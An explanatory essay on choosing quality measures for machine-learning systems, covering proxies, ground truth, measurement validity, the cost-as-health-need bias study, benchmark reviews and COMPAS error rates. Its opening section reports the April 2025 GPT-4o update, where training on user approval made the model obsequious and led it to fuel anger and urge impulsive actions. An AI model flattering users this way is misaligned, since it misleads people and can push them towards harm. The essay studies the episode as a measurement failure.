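# Choosing quality measures for algorithmic outputs when the target quality is hard to define

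## What a quality measure does in a learned system

A quality measure is a rule that assigns a number or grade to a system's outputs to judge how good they are. Developers of machine-learning systems train a system to raise its score, pick the version that scores best, release it if the score is high enough, and monitor the score afterwards. People want the system to achieve a target quality, such as fairness or usefulness, but often nobody has agreed on what that quality consists of or can observe it directly.

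In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions run before a release, generally looked fine, and the small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and it relied on the evaluations and the A/B test. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users then complained that the model had become obsequious. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at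 the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for how useful the model is to its users, but the scores no longer reflected that usefulness. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the scores were miscalculated. The problem is general. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that the same model can look highly effective under one metric and inadequate under another, even when both metrics use the same predictions. The choice of measure therefore partly determines how a model is judged. If nobody has defined the target quality, there is no obvious way to tell which of two conflicting scores to believe.

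### Learned systems, data and ground truth

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules that turn an input into an output, whereas in a learned system they write a procedure that works out those rules from examples. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) examines software that scores or categorises its inputs, such as software for credit scoring or ranking job applicants. It defines a learned component as any statistical model that a machine-learning procedure has built or keeps updating. The code for the learning procedure computes the model from data, and separate code runs the finished model on new cases. The quality measure is usually in neither piece of code, so a person could read all of the source code and still not know what the developers were trying to maximise.

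Quality measures matter more in learned systems than in ordinary software because the other ways to check a learned system are weak. Hauer notes in *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024) that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, and that people cannot readily interpret the inner structure of most current systems. Evaluators are left with running the system on a sample of cases and scoring the results.

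An employment office might want to predict which job seekers will stay unemployed. It trains a model on records of past job seekers, called the training data, by adjusting the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the predictions fit those records. Because a model can do well on familiar records by memorising them, the office also needs test data, which are records not used in training. The ground truth is the answer the office treats as correct for each record, here "found work" or "did not find work". The office scores the model by comparing its predictions with the ground truth.

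Ground truth is less firm than the term suggests, because it depends partly on human choices. Hauer and colleagues ask how soon an unemployed person must find a job, and how many days the job must last, for the placement to count as successful. Different answers would change the labels, and therefore every score based on them, even if the model stayed the same. Labels can also be wrong or based on guesses. For example, some developers have treated the time a person spends on a web page as a sign that the page was relevant.

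The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, separates the data further. Under its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, developers use training data to fit the learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the learning process, and testing data for an independent check before release. Testing data need to be separate because a version chosen for its high validation score may owe part of that score to luck. Suppose a hundred worthless versions of a system each guess at random on the same hundred yes-or-no cases. On average a version gets 50 right, but the best of the hundred will typically get about 62. If the developer tested that version on fresh cases, it would get about 50.

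### Four jobs for one number

A measure can serve as a training objective, a basis for choosing between versions, an acceptance test, or a monitor of the system in use, and these roles have different requirements.

A measure used as a training objective has to be automatic and quick to compute, because the learning procedure may compute it millions of times. For neural networks, it also has to register small improvements, because training usually proceeds by small steps. A count of errors stays the same when a wrong answer becomes slightly less wrong, so developers train on a smoother substitute, such as a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Even in a well-defined classification task, therefore, the measure used for training is seldom the one reported. Training also pushes a system towards whatever improves the score, including faults that the measure misses.

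Choosing between versions is less demanding in one respect, because the measure only has to rank them correctly and be precise enough to separate close rivals. If it overrates every candidate by ten points, the best one still comes out on top. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that companies use to predict how users will react to a new feature. A model for screening ideas doesn't need to estimate their effects precisely as long as it separates promising ideas from poor ones, but a model that supports a launch decision has to get the size of the benefits and harms right.

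An acceptance test needs that absolute level, because a system can be better than its previous version and still be bad. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats purely relative descriptions as a separate defect from choosing an unsuitable metric. The threshold should also be set before the results are known. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the Act's risk management rules require providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This duty takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act gives no figure, and Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that no purely technical method could supply one, because a threshold depends on a judgement about which errors people should have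 to accept.

In monitoring, unlike the other jobs, the ground truth comes late or never. The employment office will not know for months whether today's predictions were right, so until then it has to watch indirect signs, such as complaints or a change in the kind of people who apply. Specialists watch several things at once. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) sorts the evidence that a monitoring method works into seven kinds, including response quality, data quality, business impact and human evaluation. A system's uses can also change. Chou and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose two-week trial covers routine debugging, but which users then adopt for moving code from one platform to another. More debugging data would not show how well the assistant does this new task.

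One measure often serves several of these purposes, as in the ChatGPT update. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions supplied a new reward signal in training. The same kind of reaction was among the metrics in the A/B test, and OpenAI launched the update because the test users responded favourably. That test was poorly suited to catching a fault that training on users' approval had encouraged. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI suspects that the thumbs data were only one of several changes that together caused the fault, though each had looked beneficial alone. User feedback also helped to expose the fault, as one of the signals that the company monitored over the weekend after the release.

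Reusing a number saves money and lets people compare results from one stage to the next, but they may infer the wrong thing from it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) attributes this failure to treating observations generated for one purpose as evidence for a different claim, even though the observations may be accurate. Chou and colleagues conclude that each metric should have a stated role in a decision. For example, an evaluation of one debugging task may only help developers find a weakness, while a rare but damaging failure may be enough to stop a launch even if average quality has improved.

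### The long chain of responsibilities

Different people set these roles at different times. Hauer and colleagues divide the development of a decision system into eight phases, based on an earlier model by Zweig and others called the "long chain of responsibilities". The table traces the quality measure through these phases.

| Phase | Work in this phase | Place of the measure | Who holds the choice |
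|---|---|---|---|
| A. Requirements | Stating what the system must achieve, and where | Choice of measure and threshold; success criteria for the wider goal | Customer and software provider together, or the provider alone for a general product; the operator for the wider goal |
| B. Data collection | Gathering or buying records | Choice of how to count complex terms such as "placed in work" | Collectors or buyers of the data, and whoever approves the definitions |
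| C. Training data | Labelling, selecting and cleaning records | Creation of the ground truth behind later scores | Organisers of the labelling, curators of the data set |
| D. Choice of method | Trying out learning procedures and settings | Application: the best score wins | Data science team |
| E. Training | Fitting the model | Choice of any separate training measure, and its application | The people who train the system |
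| F. Quality assessment | Testing on unseen data | Application against the threshold | Software team reports; operator decides whether the result is good enough |
| G. Use | Running the system under procedural rules | No new score, but the rules affect how much harm an error does | Operator |
| H. Evaluation in use | Checking whether the wider goal is met | Application of the success criteria from phase A | Operator |

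The table shows that much of the choice of measure happens outside phase A, where it formally belongs. For example, someone who decides in phase B that a job must last a certain number of days changes the meaning of "correct", perhaps without ever seeing the requirements document. In practice, phases D, E and F also form a loop in which a team trains, evaluates, changes a setting and trains again. If the team consults the test data in every round, those data stop being an independent check, because the team may choose settings that scored well on them by chance.

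Whoever formally holds the choice does not always make it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds no widely accepted guidelines for picking a metric and observes that the decision typically falls to data analysts and data scientists. They know the metrics but may know much less about how an error harms the person it affects, who does not appear in the last column. In the scheme of Hauer and colleagues, people affected by a system can belong to the "forum", the audience to which developers and operators owe an explanation, but that lets them question the choice after someone else has made it.

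Decisions late in the chain can also invalidate assumptions made early. Hauer and colleagues note that a lower threshold may be acceptable if a human makes the final decision than if the system acts by itself. An operator who drops the human review in phase G therefore invalidates a threshold set in phase A, even if the system's scores haven't changed. The AI Act similarly divides the work between organisations. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the provider, who develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must justify the choice of metrics, while the deployer, who uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance.

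Hauer and colleagues exclude generative systems, which produce text or images, but the chain still fits the ChatGPT case reasonably well. One company filled nearly every role. It chose the reward signals (phase E), ran the offline evaluations (phase F) and monitored the model in use (phase H).

### Quality of the component and success of its use

Phase F concerns how many errors the system makes, while phase H concerns whether using it achieves what the operator wanted. An Austrian system that predicted the risk of future unemployment illustrates the difference. Hauer and colleagues report that, according to the company that built it, the wider goal was to spend as little as possible on further education and bring as many people as possible into the job market. The evaluation of the system itself counted correct predictions. A correct prediction that somebody will remain unemployed does not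 show whether a training course would help that person, so an office could have an excellent predictor and still spend its money on the wrong people. A mediocre predictor, on the other hand, may do some good if it prompts staff to talk to job seekers they would have overlooked.

The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is closer to phase H than to phase F. Machine-learning practice mostly stays with phase F. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues trace this to researchers' habit of comparing models with one another rather than judging whether a model suits a particular application.

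Even a perfect measurement of a model would not settle how a system built on it will behave. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical assistants that run on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first response. The other requires the model to ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The assistants behave differently, but any score for the model alone is the same for both. Behaviour in use depends on the model, the software around it and the setting, so a test of the model can replace a test of the whole system only if the software and setting stay fixed or make no difference.

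*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) puts the gap into a formula. Let B be a model's performance on a benchmark, a standard test set, and D its performance in deployment. Then, approximately,

D − B = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

where each Γ is the contribution of one assumption behind the benchmark, for example that the test cases resemble real patients. If every assumption holds, the terms are close to zero and the benchmark score carries over. The sum is only approximate, because the size of each term depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, and the formula is meant as a guide to which assumptions to test first. It covers cases such as a sepsis-warning model that, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recounts, did clearly worse in an outside hospital system than its developer had reported. It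 does not cover the Austrian case. The subtraction presupposes the same measure on both sides, and a count of correct predictions and a number of people in work are different quantities.

### An easy case and a hard one

Quality is easy to measure for some outputs. A program has sorted a list of numbers correctly if no item in the output is larger than the item after it, and the output contains exactly the items of the input, each as often as before. The second condition is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. Together the two conditions fully define correct sorting, so any output that passes is correctly sorted. The check needs no human labels and takes very little computation, so a developer can use it to compare versions, to decide whether to accept a program, and to monitor it for years.

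A meeting summary cannot be checked this way, because many different summaries of the same meeting are acceptable. Someone who missed the meeting may want the whole discussion, while a manager may want only the decisions. Summaries can also fail in different ways. For example, every sentence can be true while the most important decision is missing. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) therefore scores accuracy, completeness and coverage separately. It uses accuracy as a minimum standard for release and as a secondary monitoring metric. It uses completeness and coverage to choose between models if the product aims to retain as much of the meeting as possible. The paper advises against averaging the three raw scores, because completeness and coverage are not on comparable scales. A team that wants a single number must first decide how much each kind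 of fault should count.

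## How a vague quality is turned into a number

Turning a quality people want into a number on a test report takes several choices, such as how to weight the faults in a meeting summary. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sorts these choices into four levels, using a scheme adapted from political science. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) had used the scheme there to clarify disputes about measuring concepts such as democracy.

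| Level | What it contains | Example: text that demeans social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every meaning people attach to the quality | Anything somebody might regard as demeaning to any group |
| Working definition | One explicit meaning, tied to features that an observer can detect | Particular linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups, and a rule for combining their counts |
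| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the scores | Annotators, written guidelines and a way to add up their counts |
| Measurements | The scores | A number for each output and a total for the whole set |

The background concept is the target quality before anyone has narrowed it down. Narrowing it produces a working definition, which Wallach and colleagues call a "systematized concept". Operationalization then turns that definition into a measurement instrument.

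The levels help show what a disagreement is about. Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who doubts that Mexico, before its long-dominant party handed over power in 2000, deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy. The researcher may think the scoring procedure misapplied the study's definition, or may reject the definition itself, perhaps because it covers elections and ignores social equality. More careful scoring can settle only the first objection.

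### Choosing a working definition

Suppose a company wants to know how much demeaning text its chatbot produces. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, the evaluators first choose social groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then adopt a published definition, which covers text that has dehumanising or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. The definition is still too broad, because two careful readers could apply it to the same sentence and disagree.

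The evaluators therefore turn to social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology to find out which features of a text make it demeaning. They arrive at a list of linguistic patterns:

- equating a group with an animal
- calling for a group to receive animal-like treatment
- equating a group with an inanimate object
- attributing object-like qualities to a group
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

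Each pattern gets an indicator, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in one output. Adding an output's indicators gives the amount of demeaning text in it, and adding these amounts across all outputs gives the total for the set.

The rule for adding up the scores is part of the working definition because it rests on an assumption about the quality being measured. Unweighted addition treats comparing someone to a disease as no more or less demeaning than comparing them to an object, and two mild remarks as worse than one vicious one. Evaluators who disagree would need to assign weights and justify them.

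At this point nobody has decided who will read the outputs or what software to use. Wallach and colleagues want to delay these decisions because people who could not follow a discussion of classifiers can still debate a list of patterns. A colleague might notice that the list leaves out common slurs, and members of the chosen groups might object that it also leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". If the company had built a classifier first, these people could have found the gaps only by studying how it behaved.

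### Building the instrument and using it

The evaluators now need somebody to count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, while members of the groups may recognise insults that outsiders miss. Crowdworkers, whom companies hire online for small tasks, are probably cheapest but may need more training. Whoever does the work needs guidelines that define each pattern and give examples and counterexamples. The evaluators also need a pilot study to expose ambiguities in the guidelines.

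Software can do the counting too. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the framework, uses the same patterns but proposes a classifier that marks each one as present or absent in an output. Marking presence instead of counting occurrences can reverse a comparison. Suppose two chatbots each produce ten outputs. The first makes six demeaning comparisons in one output and none in the other nine. The second makes one demeaning comparison in each of four outputs. The first chatbot is worse by total occurrences, 6 to 4, but the second is worse by the number of outputs that contain any demeaning comparison, 4 to 1.

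The result also depends on which outputs the evaluators score. A random sample from ordinary use shows how often a typical user would see demeaning text. The chatbot's replies to people trying to provoke it are more useful for designing safeguards, and will probably contain more demeaning text. An unreleased chatbot has no record of ordinary use. Wallach and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot simply replay messages users sent to an older system, because what people type depends on the replies they have just received. Evaluators can simulate users instead, but they have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

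Even a quality that sounds technical involves many such decisions. For example, a model regurgitates its training data when it reproduces passages word for word or nearly so. Evaluators who measure this have to decide whether a match must be at least 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) long or at least 50, and whether a translated passage counts as a near copy. Regurgitation is central to several copyright and privacy disputes, so a party to one of them could gain or lose from these choices.

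AI tools have made it much easier to produce candidate instruments. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, notes that AI can draft rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) and measure what they would imply. Choosing the one that fits the research question still takes theory and knowledge of the setting. Evaluators may also have to revise the working definition if annotators cannot apply a pattern consistently or if checking for it is too expensive.

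### Why the step is hard

Some qualities are abstract and cannot be observed directly. To get from the background concept to a working definition, evaluators therefore need a theory of what the quality causes or consists of. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, uses over-reliance on AI as an example. Evaluators could observe how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. Checking is plausibly linked to over-reliance, but this measure would not distinguish a teacher who skims every quiz from one who reads them. The measurements are also hard to check, because there are no agreed true scores to compare them with.

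A concept is contested when people hold different, sometimes incompatible, views of what it means. Adcock and Collier contrast "triangle", which almost everyone defines the same way, with "democracy". Hate speech is a contested concept in AI evaluation. Some define it as speech that promotes violence, and others as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A text can deny a group's standing without promoting violence. Evaluators have to choose a meaning when they write the working definition, and improving the instrument cannot settle that choice. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many disputes that appear to be about mathematical definitions of fairness are really about what fairness is.

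Qualities that depend on context cause problems mainly at the levels of the instrument and the measurements, because the same score can mean different things in different places. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation in five countries that counted party membership as a form of participation. Membership meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something different in the United States, so the researchers kept their definition of participation but changed the instrument there, counting involvement in election campaigns instead. A developer who tests a chatbot in several languages may have to do the same, since a list of insults translated word for word can miss the ones people use.

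Many qualities also have several parts, and more of one can mean less of another. On many accounts, democracy includes both majority rule and minority rights, but a majority can vote to take rights away. Scholars have treated the two as components of a single concept, as separate dimensions, or as the basis for different subtypes of democracy. The working definition has to reflect this choice by stating whether and how the parts combine, and the instrument has to apply that rule. If the parts are combined into a single total, a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

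Finally, people may recognise a quality, or its absence, only when they see a case, and the working definition then has to change after the measurements are made. Political scientists who defined democracy by its procedures, such as free elections, found that some Central and South American countries scored well even though the military still controlled whole areas of policy. It seemed wrong to call these countries democratic, so scholars added the condition that the elected government must have reasonable power to rule. Adcock and Collier call such a change a "friendly amendment" because it brings the definition closer to what its users already had in mind.

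If nobody writes a working definition, the people who apply the instrument have to supply their own. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both define stereotypes only in general terms and rely on crowdworkers, who may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The scores combine the crowdworkers' different answers, and a reader cannot separate them.

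### When cost stood in for health need

Many measures rely on a proxy, as OpenAI's offline evaluations did. One well-documented failure of a proxy comes from American hospitals, which run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs more appointments and more attention from nurses. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

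Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The product used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

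This design involves two substitutions. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care. The developer then used cost to represent need. Cost seemed reasonable because insurers record it in detail, sicker people generally cost more to treat, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Using cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

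The researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a corrected selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

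The software predicted cost reasonably well, and about equally accurately for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. Even a perfect prediction of cost would have included this gap, whatever its causes.

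To test the effect of the proxy alone, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
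| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The cost model ranks first and the chronic-conditions model last when quality is measured by the share of costs a model captures, but the order reverses when it is measured by the share of chronic conditions. An evaluator who tested the original software against cost, as the actuaries did, would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the test used the same proxy as the training.

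The 26.7% in this experiment is well below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation swapped patients according to their recorded health, which a hospital would not know in advance, whereas the new model had to predict health from the previous year's claims. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what changing the predicted outcome would achieve in practice. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it understates illness among people with poor access to care if they are more likely to go undiagnosed. As in the Austrian employment system, predicting who is worst off does not show who would benefit from help.

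The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the training method.

### Errors that differ between groups

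The failure has a simple mathematical form. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error:

measurement = target + error

If someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler, the errors are usually small and scatter around zero, so the average gets close to the true height. Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that on dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove this error, and comparing men's profiles with women's would exaggerate the difference in height.

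In the health example, let H be a patient's need, expressed as the cost of the care that someone with those illnesses would normally receive. Let C be the patient's actual cost. Then C = H + e, where e is negative for anyone who receives less care than normal. Suppose the software gives a patient the score r, meaning a predicted cost of r dollars, and suppose that its predictions are right on average for each group g. The average need of patients in that group with that score is then

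E[H | r, g] = r − E[e | r, g]

where E stands for an average and the terms after the bar say which patients it covers.

An average error that is the same in both groups does little harm to the selection. If everyone receives $1,000 less care than they need, every score is $1,000 too low, but the ranking stays the same, and so does the top 3%. Errors that differ between groups change the ranking. If White patients are the reference, with an average error of zero, the study's gap of $1,801 is the average shortfall for Black patients. At any given score, Black patients then need $1,801 more care on average than White patients, so they have to be sicker to reach the same threshold.

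The formula also explains why more data and a better learning procedure would not have helped. Both bring the score closer to C, and e is part of C. Removing race from the inputs doesn't remove e either, as the original software shows.

The same problem can arise in hiring. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) discusses using past salary to represent an employee's quality. If earlier employers paid women less than men for equally good work, e is negative for women, and a system that predicts salary accurately will undervalue them.

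Errors can follow patterns other than group differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcomes that cover only the part of a skill that AI makes easier, and of scores that rise because the writing is more fluent or longer. A test of writing quality could have both faults if it ignored the strength of the argument and rewarded length.

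Errors can also occur when the thing to be measured seems concrete. Jacobs and Wallach describe a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that assessed each claimant's income over a rolling month. The system recorded each payment correctly, but a worker paid monthly wages of £1,000 on March 30 and April 29 could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month and lose benefits as a result.

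### What language-model benchmarks define

Researchers who build benchmarks for language models face the same choices, usually with more abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts assessed the rest. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring rules, and the conclusions in its paper.

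According to the review, 78.2% of the papers defined the quality they measured, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so roughly six in ten benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. The 47.8% figure is approximate, because the appendix lists the definitions of 225 benchmarks as contested and 203 as widely agreed, which would put the contested share slightly above half. In 61.2% of cases, the quality was a composite of several abilities. For example, an "agentic" benchmark may combine recognising what a user wants with producing output in the right format.

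Other weaknesses made the scores harder to interpret:

- Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real difference from luck.
- Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.
- In 12.3% of cases the authors took their test questions entirely from data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics exam that bans calculators, whose questions therefore use convenient numbers. A high score on it is weak evidence of skill with awkward ones.
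- About a fifth, 21.1%, required answers in a specific format, so a model could lose marks for formatting when the benchmark was meant to test something else.

Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was often poor. They agreed on whether a paper explicitly defined its target 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both had answered yes or no by tossing coins. They agreed 48.8% of the time on whether the concept was contested, and 37.8% of the time on how the paper selected its questions. The reviewers seem to have lacked a shared working definition of "defined" and "contested", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The broader finding that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area is safer. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

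*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes beyond what these results support when it cites them to conclude that the systematic lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. A benchmark with a contested definition can still be informative if its authors say which meaning they chose, as Bean and colleagues recommend. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may also be sound, although its users have to trust that it is. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of such problems, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

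### Whether a rough measure is good enough

Wallach and colleagues report a common objection to all this work, which is that current evaluations may be flawed but they "kind of work" and everyone uses them. The objection has some force, because a crude measure is adequate if its errors would not change the decision. For example, the cost model in the health study found patients much sicker than average. The top 3% by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. A hospital that only wanted a list of people with above-average needs might have been satisfied with that model.

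Wallach and colleagues reply that evaluations of this quality are no longer sufficient, because companies are deploying generative systems in more and more settings and the limitations of the evaluations are well known. This does not show that better measures would lead to different decisions, but the health study does, at least for one kind of decision. Its three models predicted different outcomes, any of which a developer could have justified, and their predictions were highly correlated. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%. Measures that are closely correlated across a whole population can still place different people at the top, which is where a programme with few places selects from.

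People sometimes expect human review to make up for a rough score. In the health study, doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

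The extra effort that greater care requires is also a fair concern. Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators don't always need to consult social scientists, and ask for stronger evidence where more is at stake. Writing down a working definition takes much less work than building a benchmark, and it at least lets other people find the mistakes.

### Whether some qualities should be measured at all

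Some critics object to scoring qualities such as dignity or fairness at all. They may feel that a score leaves out most of what matters and makes a political choice look like a technical result. Jacobs and Wallach, who share part of this concern, argue that people should debate values openly, because mathematics makes such debates less accessible to the people a system is most likely to affect.

One reply is that measurement need not begin with numbers. Adcock and Collier designed their framework for both qualitative and quantitative research, and they count the results of qualitative classification as scores. Evaluators could sort a chatbot's responses into described categories and explain each judgement, without claiming that one response is 1.7 times as demeaning as another. This helps with evaluation but less with training, because the learning procedure still needs a numerical signal.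 Developers who refuse to define respectful behaviour will still train the chatbot on something else, such as users' ratings, and any respect it shows will be a by-product.

Measuring can also do harm. In the chatbot example, choosing three social groups gives every other group a lower priority. If the company uses the measure to filter outputs, it may block replies to members of the three groups who want help writing about their own experience of abuse. A better definition can reduce such harms, but Wallach and colleagues note that in the social sciences, a better understanding of a problem has often failed to produce good policy.

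A more radical objection is to automating the decision at all. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that more data and automated decisions are the wrong answer to some problems. Their example is predictive policing, where a more accurate model would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system. The two warning signs they describe are that a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the available information, and that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. A hospital can replace cost with a better indicator of health, but a police force whose records all reflect where its officers chose to patrol may have no better indicator. Kusner and Loftus argue that in such cases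 an algorithm would only hide the problem, and the system itself needs fundamental change.

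## Choosing a measure for classifications and rankings

Many decision systems classify people, for example by marking a defendant as high risk, or rank them, for example by ordering patients by need. Even if everyone accepts the ground truth, evaluators still have to decide how to count a system's mistakes.

### Four counts and the rates built from them

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly use them to decide whom to release before trial. Its report *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with later arrests. It treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The results for 7,214 defendants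 were as follows.

| | Score 1–4 (not flagged) | Score 5–10 (flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 2,681 true negatives | 1,282 false positives |
| Reoffended | 1,216 false negatives | 2,035 true positives |

A "positive" is a case of the kind the system is meant to detect, so a true positive here is someone COMPAS flagged who did reoffend. The common error measures are all fractions made from these four counts.

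| Measure | Question | Who might ask it | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all predictions were right? | Someone who considers both kinds of error equally bad | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity (true-positive rate, TPR) | What share of the people who reoffended did the system flag? | A future victim, or an official responsible for public safety | 62.6% |
| Specificity | What share of the people who did not reoffend did the system leave unflagged? | A defence lawyer | 67.7% |
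| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate, FPR) | What share of the people who did not reoffend did the system flag? | A defendant who will not reoffend | 32.3% |
| Precision (positive predictive value, PPV) | What share of the people the system flagged did reoffend? | A judge looking at a high score | 61.4% |

These measures are easy to confuse. ProPublica's summary says that the COMPAS score correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but that figure is its precision. Its accuracy, which also counts the people it rightly left unflagged, is 65%.

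Who an error harms depends on the application. In *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, Zweig and Krafft compare a bank looking for creditworthy customers with a state looking for terrorists. The bank loses money on a false positive, while a false negative harms an applicant who would have repaid. In the search for terrorists, a false positive harms an innocent person, and a false negative endangers everyone else.

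All these rates also depend on the threshold. If a court flagged only scores of 8 to 10, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who go on to reoffend. An evaluator can therefore make almost any tool look good by reporting one rate without the other.

### False alarms when the target is rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked June 2012 slides from the US National Security Agency about a program that searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The analysts had about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) seen in Pakistan, and only seven belonged to known couriers. They trained a model on six of the seven, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. They set the threshold so that the model found half of the known couriers.

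At that threshold the false-alarm rate was 0.18%. Among 55 million selectors, nearly all belonging to innocent people, this rate gives about 99,000 false alarms. After the analysts added more training data, the rate fell to 0.008%, which still gives about 4,400. The number of innocent people flagged may be somewhat lower, because one person can have several selectors.

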